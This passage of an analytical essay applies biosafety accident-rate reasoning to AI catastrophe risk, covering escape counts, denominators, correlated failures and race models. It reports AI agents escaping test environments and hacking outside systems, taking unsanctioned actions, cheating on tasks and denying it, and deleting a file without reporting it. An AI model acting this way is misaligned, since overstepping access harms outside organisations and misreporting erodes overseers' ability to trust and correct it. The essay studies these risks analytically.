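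A biosecurity researcher who discussed these figures in an online forum thought the true rate per worker was at least ten times lower, partly because most accidents don't infect anyone and most infections don't spread. The calculation already allows for both. The researcher also noted that most people in high-containment laboratories work on other things, but that reduces the number of worker-years, not the risk of each one. A tenfold cut could still be right, because the infection rate rests on three cases at one institute, and Gryphon's spread probability, if it applied, would lower the estimate by more than a factor of ten.

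The historical record is too short to test the estimate per laboratory-year in the same way. At the top figure of 0.1%, 14 laboratories would have an 87% chance of not starting a pandemic in a decade. By the rule of three, ruling out 0.1% would take 3,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, or more than 200 years for those 14 laboratories. Ruling out 0.01% would take them over 2,000 years. No pandemic is known to have come from this research, which is what both the critics and Fouchier would have predicted.

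### Why COVID-19 doesn't settle the number

Confirmation that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would change the debate, but there is none. In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. That June, a World Health Organization advisory group said the weight of the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it needed. In a 2024 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, most experts favoured a natural origin, while about a fifth thought some other origin more likely than not.

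Dhawan and colleagues scored the pandemic against 33 signs of a laboratory outbreak and found 19 of them, as many as in any of the seven outbreaks they had used to draw up the list. But those signs include misinformation and slow government communication, which are also common in natural epidemics, so a score of 19 means little unless we know how natural outbreaks score.

Even a firm answer about the virus's origin would leave *p* uncertain. If the virus came from an animal market, the research record would still be too short to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. If it came from research, analysts would have to decide whether the relevant activity was engineering viruses, growing natural ones or collecting samples from bats. They would then divide one event by a very uncertain estimate of the laboratory-years spent on that activity worldwide. A research origin would still be a strong reason to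 take laboratory accidents seriously and to doubt any calculation that made them negligible.

### Which factors are better known

The estimate of the infection rate has improved the most. Klotz's later and larger search of the select agent records gave a result close to the critics' 0.2%. A few tenths of a percent is therefore a reasonable starting point for an ordinary US facility, though the true rate is probably higher because some infections are missed. It is still unknown how much lower the rate is in a laboratory with Fouchier's precautions, because Gryphon had to take the error rates needed to calculate the difference from elsewhere.

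The probability of spread is hardly better known than it was in 2014. Gryphon's models were more detailed, but the estimates still range from 0.4% to 60%, depending on the virus and on whether an infected worker isolates. The number of laboratories is also uncertain. Williams and colleagues cite a count of at least 460 BSL-3 or enhanced BSL-3 laboratories worldwide, but Merler and colleagues had reported 1,362 in the United States alone for 2008.

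Some of this ignorance would be cheap to fix. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and tracking, which is 0.1% of one institute's budget. They also proposed a national database of accidents and near misses, like the one US aviation created after a 1974 crash. Another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but its warning never reached the rest of the industry. By 2022, Casagrande's team had begun watching people work in real and simulated settings to count how often they spill things or forget to wash their hands. Casagrande told Undark that such studies would probably miss the worst mistakes, such as traveling after a possible exposure despite being told not to.

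## What would a laboratory-year and an escape be in AI?

In 2026, AI systems under test got into computers belonging to outside organisations, and people soon compared these incidents with laboratory leaks. Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, made the comparison in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He wanted the US government to make AI companies report incidents, oversee systems that companies use only internally, and set "speed limits" on development. He approved of the White House's ban that July on funding gain-of-function research, but he opposed stopping AI development. Whether the two fields should be treated so differently depends on how large the benefits of each are and whether other countries would hold back too, and the comparison alone can't establish either.

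The virologist Angela Rasmussen used the comparison to defend her field. Her *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026) retold the AI incidents as a satire in which viruses keep leaking from "Lab 1" and "Lab 2" and nobody steps in. She complained that virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, while AI companies regulate themselves. She also wrote that virologists aren't allowed to take catastrophic risks, which critics of the ferret experiments had disputed. Her point about the rules was stronger, because they had at least given both sides of the flu dispute an accident record to argue about.

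AI safety researchers have also applied the comparison to their own experiments. Some deliberately build models that deceive or overpower a weak overseer, to learn how such failures arise. A critic in an online discussion said that the arguments for this work are the same ones people use for gain-of-function research. A defender replied that a weak model that defeats a weak overseer poses no risk of leaking, but accepted that training capable models for dangerous tasks carries real risks. The defender also thought that people underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because the people least worried about the work are the most likely to do it; the same would apply to virologists.

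David Manheim, who helped compile the worldwide list of laboratory accidents for 1975 to 2016, thinks the comparison is mostly misleading. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which researchers study intensively, whereas AI could also do harm through computers, infrastructure, the economy or politics. It adds that AI incident reporting lacks the clear standards that disease reporting has. This second point is now somewhat out of date, since the EU and California have passed laws that require some reports.

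One reader replied that whether an analogy is good depends on which similarity an argument uses. This seems right, and the laboratory calculation uses only a few similarities, so it makes sense to check them one at a time.

### The missing estimate

Nobody appears to have published a probability of catastrophe per developer-year, the counterpart of the critics' 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. The closest thing is a qualitative judgment in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models the AI company Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

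"Very low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million. If ten companies each carried that risk every year for ten years, the combined risk would be nearly 10% in the first case and 0.01% in the second. The judgment also covers one company's models at one time, while a developer-year would include everything the company trained, tested and released over 12 months.

### Companies, training runs or copies

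The obvious counterpart to a laboratory is a company. Companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to stop, and a government can license or inspect them. Choosing which companies to count is harder.

One could count every company that trains a model with more than some amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used less than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that outsiders had assumed far more. A pseudonymous forum user thought this was bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because unmonitored clusters might soon be powerful enough to be dangerous (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

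Another user pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, a limit of 10^26 would still identify Anthropic as a leading developer, but it would miss most of the models that made it one. The limit would be less reliable for a company that had only the smaller models. Roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, would take about three months to perform 10^26 operations. That is expensive, but many organisations could afford it.

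The leading developers also do not control most of the hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest may not be used for frontier models, but its owners could use it for them. *N* might therefore be five today and several times that in a few years, so assuming a constant *N* for a decade would be a mistake.

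Training runs would be a better unit if the danger comes mainly from creating a new model. OpenAI published data on 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, or about three a year (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). At that pace, a 0.1% risk per run would be about 0.3% per developer-year. But a run has no clear end, because after a model has learned to predict text, developers continue training it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results, and they may update it again after release.

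The third option is to count running copies of a model, or the hours they run. This resembles the worker-hours that Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred, since it measures actual exposure. But copies of one model have the same flaws and may all fail once the circumstances change, so a million copies doing the same task safely is much weaker evidence than a million independent trials.

For a calculation about catastrophe, the company is probably the best of the three units, because someone can at least act on the answer. But it has the same defect as the select agent facility, because a company with one cautious project counts the same as a company with 50 reckless ones.

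### What counts as an escape

An escape in AI would be a system acting outside the environment that its developer set for it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their testing environment and got into another AI company's systems, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations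 and internal use* (October 2026) reports further unintended actions on real websites, with minimal impact.

The number of escapes is therefore no longer zero under any reasonable definition, but the count depends greatly on which definition one uses. OpenAI's models left an environment that was supposed to confine them. In Anthropic's four incidents, the tests were connected to the internet by mistake, so the models were never confined. This resembles the CDC accident in which staff sent out live anthrax that they believed was dead. The British testers had allowed internet access on purpose, so Mythos 5 exceeded its task without breaking out of anything.

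Only the July incident clearly counts as an escape if the term means breaking out of confinement, but all of the incidents count, including the minor ones from October, if it means any unauthorised action in the outside world. Biosafety specialists can distinguish an incident from an infection and an infection from an escape. AI developers have no agreed scale like this, although Anthropic called the October cases significantly less severe than its earlier ones.

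### Why the incidents don't give a rate

A rate needs a count of events and a count of opportunities, and both are unclear here. Early accounts of the July incident suggested that one or two agents, meaning copies of a model working on a task, had attacked Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that roughly 700 had done so over six days. The incident is one escape if we count by company, or about 700 if we count each running copy.

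The choice of denominator matters even more. After the July incident, Anthropic searched its transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and found three cases of unauthorised access. It later found a fourth and searched a much larger set. The table divides these cases and the nine from the British tests by each available denominator.

| Cases | Opportunities counted | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
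| 9 | 43 runs of one British security test | 1 in 5 |
| 3 | about 141,000 security test transcripts in the first search | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 | 9.2 million transcripts that the second search flagged for closer review | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 | about 481 million transcripts in the whole second search | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. That is close to the 40-million-fold gap between Fouchier and the critics, but this gap arose without any disagreement. The British tests gave a capable model a hacking task with the usual safeguards turned off. The set of 481 million transcripts was deliberately broad and included many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Converting either figure to an annual rate would require knowing how much of each kind of work a company does and how often its models could do harm if they tried.

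The count also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic missed the fourth case at first because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which it found while gathering material for METR. A company that never looks will report no escapes, so comparing companies by their published escapes would penalise the ones that search hardest. Mandatory reporting, as Borelli proposed, would improve the count of escapes, but companies would also have to publish how many tests they run and under what conditions.

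### Whether an escape would become a catastrophe

For flu, the spread probability was uncertain but meaningful, because Merler and colleagues could base their simulation on how people mix and how past pandemics had spread.

A simulation of an AI escape has no comparable input. An escaped system might copy itself onto other computers, so one could define a reproduction number as the average number of new copies each copy makes. This number would not measure the danger, because a single copy with access to the right machinery might do enormous damage and a million copies might do nothing harmful.

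The branching process also assumes that each case infects others independently. METR found that about 1,200 agents in the July incident had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner. What one agent learned could help all the others, which doesn't happen with flu patients. A sufficiently capable AI system might also change its plans in response to attempts to shut it down, which a virus can't do when officials close schools.

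Defenders adapt too. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked, said it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, according to ABC News. A model of spread would have to predict how attackers and defenders respond to each other while both improve quickly. Manheim's objection about the many ways AI could do harm is strongest here, because an analyst can't assign probabilities to routes nobody has thought of.

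The incidents so far hardly narrow the range. If we count the one at OpenAI, Anthropic's four, and the British tests as one, there have been six escapes. None was followed by a catastrophe, which is compatible with a spread probability as high as 39%, the same limit as for the six SARS infections of 2003 and 2004. Even that limit applies only to the systems that escaped. Unlike the SARS virus in the freezer, which was no more dangerous in 2004 than in 2003, AI models will be more capable next year than they are this year.

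It is also unclear what would count as the AI equivalent of a pandemic. A flu pandemic is a recognisable event, but an AI catastrophe could be anything from a long failure of the power grid to human extinction. Analysts would need to choose one outcome before they could give a spread probability, which might be thousands of times higher for a grid failure than for extinction.

### A probability that changes as models improve

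Klotz's formula uses the same *p* every year, which was a tolerable approximation for laboratories, where the microbes and equipment change slowly, but is a poor one for AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in one developer-year. They also warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

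*p* would be easier to estimate if it followed a published measure of progress, such as pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text before its developers teach it to act as an assistant, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, and Faisal reports that three OpenAI models with almost identical loss scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability.

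Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't measure danger. A more capable model can do more harm if it tries, but it may also be better at following instructions, and people can fix known weaknesses. For example, the UK AI Security Institute no longer enables internet access by default in its security tests. So *p* could fall in some years, although growing capability is a good reason to expect the possible damage to increase.

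The formula can handle a changing *p* if each year gets its own value. Suppose that one company's annual risk starts at 0.01% and doubles every year for ten years. The total risk is about 10%, and more than half of it falls in the final year. The risk over the first five years is only 0.3%, so they would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe. Using the average risk of those five years to predict the whole decade would give 0.6%, about a sixteenth of the true figure. It is hard to know whether *p* doubles, stays level or falls, because a few years without a catastrophe are consistent with all three.

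### Harm without an escape

Virologists never intend their viruses to infect people outside the laboratory, but AI companies build most of their systems for people outside the company to use, and some let anyone download the whole model. A perfect barrier around the testing environment would not prevent a catastrophe that came from a customer misusing a model, or from a model doing something its developer hadn't foreseen while carrying out an authorised task.

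In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter describing five cases in which researchers had used Claude to help modify viruses. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, reports that one involved making a deadly bird flu spread more easily between mammals, as the ferret experiments did. The virologist Kristian Andersen thought Amodei was overreacting and said that many of the examples were "just basic research". Either way, Claude had not escaped. If such an experiment did start a pandemic, the pandemic would belong in both the laboratory and AI calculations, so adding their totals would count it twice.

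A full *p* for AI would therefore add the chances of a catastrophe through escape, misuse and authorised use, which is a reasonable method when those chances are small. Suppose, purely for illustration, that escape contributes 0.01% per developer-year and the other routes together contribute 0.1%. Halving the risk of escape would then reduce the total by less than 5%. If escape made up more than half of the total, halving it would reduce the total by more than a quarter, but no data show which part is larger.

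One could estimate the chance of catastrophe per developer-year directly, without defining an escape. But this would lose the main advantage of the laboratory calculation, which used an observable infection rate to estimate the probability of something that had never happened.

### Two illustrations

The formula still produces an answer for AI, and two examples with invented inputs show how much that answer depends on the inputs chosen. Both examples assume ten developers working for ten years, or 100 developer-years.

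Illustration 1 starts from a clean record. Assume that developers have completed 50 developer-years without a catastrophe, for instance ten companies over five years. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on *p* is 3/50, or 6% a year. If *p* really were 6%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 100 developer-years would be

1 − (1 − 0.06)^100 = 99.8%

If *p* were one in a million, the chance would be 0.01%. The clean record is compatible with both values of *p*, so we can't tell from it whether a catastrophe is almost certain or almost impossible. This doesn't make 6% likely, and most people have other reasons to think the true rate is lower.

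Lowering the upper limit on the risk for the next 100 developer-years to 10% would take about 2,850 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 285 years for ten companies. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a clean record is even weaker evidence, because anyone alive to examine the record would find it clean.

Illustration 2 works backwards from a total. Assume that someone puts the chance of catastrophe over the same 100 developer-years at 10%. If every developer-year carries the same risk and the risks are independent (a doubtful assumption for companies that use similar methods), then

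*p* = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/100) = 0.105%

or about one in 950. Each company could truthfully say that it had only about a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, even though the ten of them together had a one-in-ten chance over the decade.

This 0.1% equals the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a flu laboratory only by coincidence. Their range came from infection counts and outbreak models, while the 0.1% comes from dividing an opinion about the total risk across developer-years. Honigsbaum notes that experts' probabilities of AI wiping out humanity range from 1% to 50%. If all of that risk fell within the 100 developer-years, *p* would be between 0.01% and 0.7%.

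Working backwards from a total risk can at least expose a disagreement. If a company put its own risk at one in a million per year, and its nine competitors were equally safe, the ten companies' combined risk over the decade would be 0.01%. Someone who believes the total is 10% must think either that the company has underestimated its risk about a thousandfold, or that nearly all the danger comes from its competitors.

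## Can the risks of separate AI developers be combined as if they were independent?

Spreading a 10% total risk evenly over 100 developer-years assumes that the companies' risks are independent, equally large, and unchanged when another company joins the field. None of these assumptions is quite true of AI developers. Some of the errors make the formula's total too high and others make it too low, so the net effect isn't obvious.

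### When every developer makes the same bet

AI developers read the same published research, depend on the same few suppliers and train their models in similar ways. Nobody knows yet whether this common approach is dangerous, but if it is, it is probably dangerous whichever developer uses it.

Suppose everyone knows that *p* is 1% per developer-year (an invented figure). Over 100 developer-years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Suppose instead that all developers share an approach that has a 90% chance of being safe, making *p* zero for everyone, and a 10% chance of being unsafe, making *p* 10% for everyone. The average *p* is still 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over the same period is only 10%, because a catastrophe is almost certain if the approach is unsafe and cannot happen otherwise.

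The expected number of catastrophes is one in both cases, because averages add up whether or not the events are connected. In the second case, it is the average of a 10% chance of ten catastrophes and a 90% chance of none. The expected number is useful for pandemics, since ten would kill many more people than one. But humanity can go extinct only once, so for extinction what matters is the chance that it happens at all. In the second case, multiplying 1% by 100 counts ten extinctions where only one could happen.

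The shared bet also changes when the risk arrives. The table uses the same invented figures for ten developers.

| Time | Everyone knows *p* is 1% | 10% chance that *p* is 10%, otherwise zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 5 years | 39% | 9.9% |
| 10 years | 63% | 10% |
| 20 years | 87% | 10% |

With a shared bet, about two-thirds of the ten-year risk falls in the first year. Each year without a catastrophe is also evidence that the approach is safe. After five such years, the chance that it is unsafe would have fallen from 10% to about 0.06%, whereas a *p* known to be 1% would stay at 1%. This is reassuring only if the bet stays the same. An approach that is safe for today's models could fail on much more capable ones, which would make each new generation partly a new bet.

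We can put limits on the combined risk even if we don't know how the individual risks are connected. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of them all. For ten developers at 1% each, the chance in one year is between 1% and 10%, which is a usable range. For 100 developer-years at 1% each, it is between 1% and 100%.

The flu laboratories also shared much of the uncertainty about the probability that an infection would spread. If adapting a flu virus to ferrets made it harmless to people, it would probably have done so in every laboratory. Infections were more independent, since a needle stick in Rotterdam doesn't make one in Wisconsin more likely, so the infection rate mostly varied from laboratory to laboratory.

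Shared uncertainty about the risk per laboratory makes little difference at the low end of the critics' range. For 14 laboratories over ten years, a known annual risk of 0.01% per laboratory gives a 1.4% chance of a pandemic, while a 10% chance that the annual risk is 0.1% (and otherwise zero) gives 1.3%. If the average annual risk is 0.1%, replacing a known risk with a 10% chance of 1% (and otherwise zero) lowers the chance of a pandemic from 13% to about 8%. Shared uncertainty matters most when the bad case makes disaster likely, which is much closer to what some people fear about AI than to what anyone claimed about flu research.

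### How alike are the developers?

Nobody can measure how correlated catastrophes at different AI companies are, because there haven't been any. The available evidence comes from ordinary mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

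On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, and the more accurate two models were, the more similar their mistakes were. If dangerous behaviour follows the same pattern, the most capable models, which could do the most harm, are also the least independent.

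Models from different developers also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as causes. But some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even those with nothing in common.

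*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this objection more generally, arguing that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we look at. The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally attractive, but exam writers include wrong answers meant to tempt, so two students who had never met would also agree on more than a third of the questions they both got wrong. The finding about accuracy is a little harder to explain away, though good models may miss mainly the questions with the most tempting wrong answers.

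A test of misbehaviour is more relevant. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke the rules. It hadn't prompted any of the models to cheat, and it treated its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor could miss cases. The leading developers all train models by rewarding good results, so a common cause is plausible.

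This evidence doesn't measure how strongly the companies' chances of catastrophe are connected, but it does suggest that ten companies are not ten independent trials. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about systems that combine several models, warning that the number of providers may overstate how diverse such a system is.

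### One reckless developer among ten

The calculation so far gave every developer the same *p*. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that nine developers each have an annual risk of 0.1% and a tenth has a risk of 5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 5.9%, mostly because of the tenth developer. Reducing that developer's risk to 0.1% would lower the total to 1%, whereas eliminating the risk from the other nine would lower it only to 5%.

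As with the flu laboratories, this causes little error if the analyst has the right average, since ten developers at 0.59% each would have a combined risk of 5.7%. The danger is getting the average wrong. Someone who carefully studied three of these ten companies, chosen at random, would have a 70% chance of missing the reckless one, and anyone who missed it would estimate the total at about 1%. Companies that let outsiders study them may also be more careful than the rest, which would make this mistake more likely.

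Models from different developers behave differently. One of the safety tests in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers models from many companies, measures how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, nearly 80 times as often.

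The test is good evidence that *p* probably isn't equal across companies, but an 80-fold range in cheating rates doesn't imply an 80-fold range in catastrophic risk. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A weak model that does this constantly may be less dangerous than a very capable one that does it once. A company's cheating rate also depends on which model one picks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so some of the variation is within companies. And although OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate, its agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face.

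Differences in caution matter more as the field grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It warns of the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when any member of a group can take a risky step alone, the least worried member decides whether it happens, even if all the others judge it too dangerous. Most of the 72 programmes probably never had enough computing power to be dangerous, but the argument still holds if even one does.

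The same was true of flu research. The public faced the risk from every laboratory, so Fouchier's precautions in Rotterdam did not reduce the risk from a careless laboratory elsewhere.

### How a new competitor can change everyone else's risk

In the formula, a new developer adds its own risk without changing anyone else's. Suppose five developers each have a 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, which gives a combined risk of 4.9%. A sixth with the same risk raises the total to 5.9%. If its arrival also makes all six hurry, and each one's risk rises to 1.1%, the total becomes 6.4%, and the formula with the old *p* would miss more than a third of the increase from 4.9%.

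*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why this might happen. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

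If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their "enmity". If there is a disaster, everybody gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the easiest version, no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when

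*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams therefore mean less safety. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to be the one whose missing precautions matter, but cutting them improves its chances just as much as before.

The other versions let teams know their own ability or everyone's. The table applies the published formulas to a few cases.

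| What teams know | μ | Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone's ability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only their own ability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only their own ability | 5 | 0.5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |

The last row is an exception, because adding competitors usually increases the danger in this model. When ability matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own ability, high-ability teams take full precautions. A disaster can then happen only if a low-ability team wins, which is less likely when there are more teams.

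The percentages depend on assumptions that are hard to check, namely that each team chooses its precautions once, exactly one team wins, and precautions always slow a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every firm. The most important assumption for the laboratory-year formula is that only the winner's safety counts, so losing teams cause no disasters and more teams raise the risk only by changing how the winner behaves. The model gives a reason to expect *p* to depend on *N*, but doesn't estimate how much.

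### Later models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk of "doom". Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects the result to be worse than having no powerful AI. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

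*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) separates the effect of companies working faster from the effect of adding another source of risk. In the main version of its model, the industry's total risk at a given pace of research is the same however many companies there are, so any increase must come from companies speeding up. The chance of catastrophe in this version is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. A fifth company doesn't raise it further, because the other four are already putting all the computing power they can into making their models more capable.

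Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the competition so that three companies would produce it, so these levels are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more interesting, but it also depends on the set-up. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down as the field grows, though the total risk still rises in Gan's examples with one to five companies.

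Competition need not lead to a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, and that both lose all future profits in a disaster. In their model, the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, not on the sum of the two firms' risks. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing forever no longer makes sense for either, and the leader can do better by pausing until safety catches up. In between, both racing and pausing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

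Their result gives some grounds for hope, but only if firms recognise the danger, because a company that wrongly believes the risk is tiny will race. What firms know about each other also matters. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger was lowest when nobody knew anyone's ability, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain. The difference makes sense because teams that choose their precautions only once can't respond to what a rival does later, while firms that can respond need to see a rival speeding up before it has built a large lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also finds opposing effects, since states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

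Shared methods can also give developers more reason to release early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that decide whether to release a product before they know whether it is safe. Releasing first wins customers from a rival, but this only helps if the rival's product is also safe, because an unsafe one would leave the market anyway. When the firms' technologies are similar, their products are more likely to both be safe, so each firm gains more from releasing early. For a given *p*, similarity between developers lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, but in this model it can also raise *p*, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

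Choi and colleagues also found cases where firms release early too rarely, because each waits for the other to test the market. They assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first harm, which fits a faulty car much better than a catastrophe that ends the market for everyone.

There is little evidence from outside these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* tested a simplified race on human participants and found that falling behind led to unsafe development. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, adds that a laggard can hold back a risky technology until it has caught up, if its rivals are only moderately hostile or it isn't very capable. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly with each other, yet their models had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test.

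Armstrong and colleagues thought their model could apply to other technologies where being first is an advantage. Virologists compete to publish first, but containment rules limited how much time a laboratory could save by skipping precautions, and the two rival ferret groups both joined the 2012 pause. Klotz's formula left out any effect of competition on *p*, and there is no sign that this was one of its larger errors.

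### When rivals make one another safer

A new developer could also lower the risk from other developers by finding faults in their models, inventing a safer method or building defences that protect people from their systems. In the example with five developers, adding one more would leave the total risk unchanged if it cut each company's risk by about a sixth, from 1% to 0.83%, which isn't an absurdly large effect.

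Competition alone does not explain why companies neglect safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that drug companies compete fiercely to reach the market but rarely do so by cutting safety, because regulators require extensive tests, lawsuits can be ruinous and customers prefer medicines that have proved safe. AI companies face much less pressure of this kind. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that developers could create some of this pressure by setting up a jointly owned insurer and using it to police each other. This could work for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could pay claims after human extinction.

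Voluntary restraint might help, but its effect may be limited. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, and think a cautious public project could have the same effect. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because the other companies only partly match its slowdown. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind competitors, and there is limited evidence on how well the safety measures that several developers have adopted will work in the long run.

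Whether different methods help depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of producing a dangerous system. The table compares two extremes.

| | Unrelated methods | One method, which fails for all or none |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous system is enough | 3.0% | 1% |
| All three must be dangerous | 0.0001% | 1% |

Trying three methods instead of one makes the world much safer if the safe systems can stop a dangerous one, but it creates three chances of catastrophe if a single dangerous system is enough to cause one. People who want rival developers to use different methods are therefore relying on defence being possible. Hugging Face detected the July attack largely with its own AI, which is encouraging, but those attackers were probably much less capable than the systems people fear.

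Similar models also make poor checks on one another. Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of twelve models writing computer programs, in which combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. Rivals' models are still useful as checks, but it would be wrong to multiply their failure rates together as Fouchier did for his safeguards.

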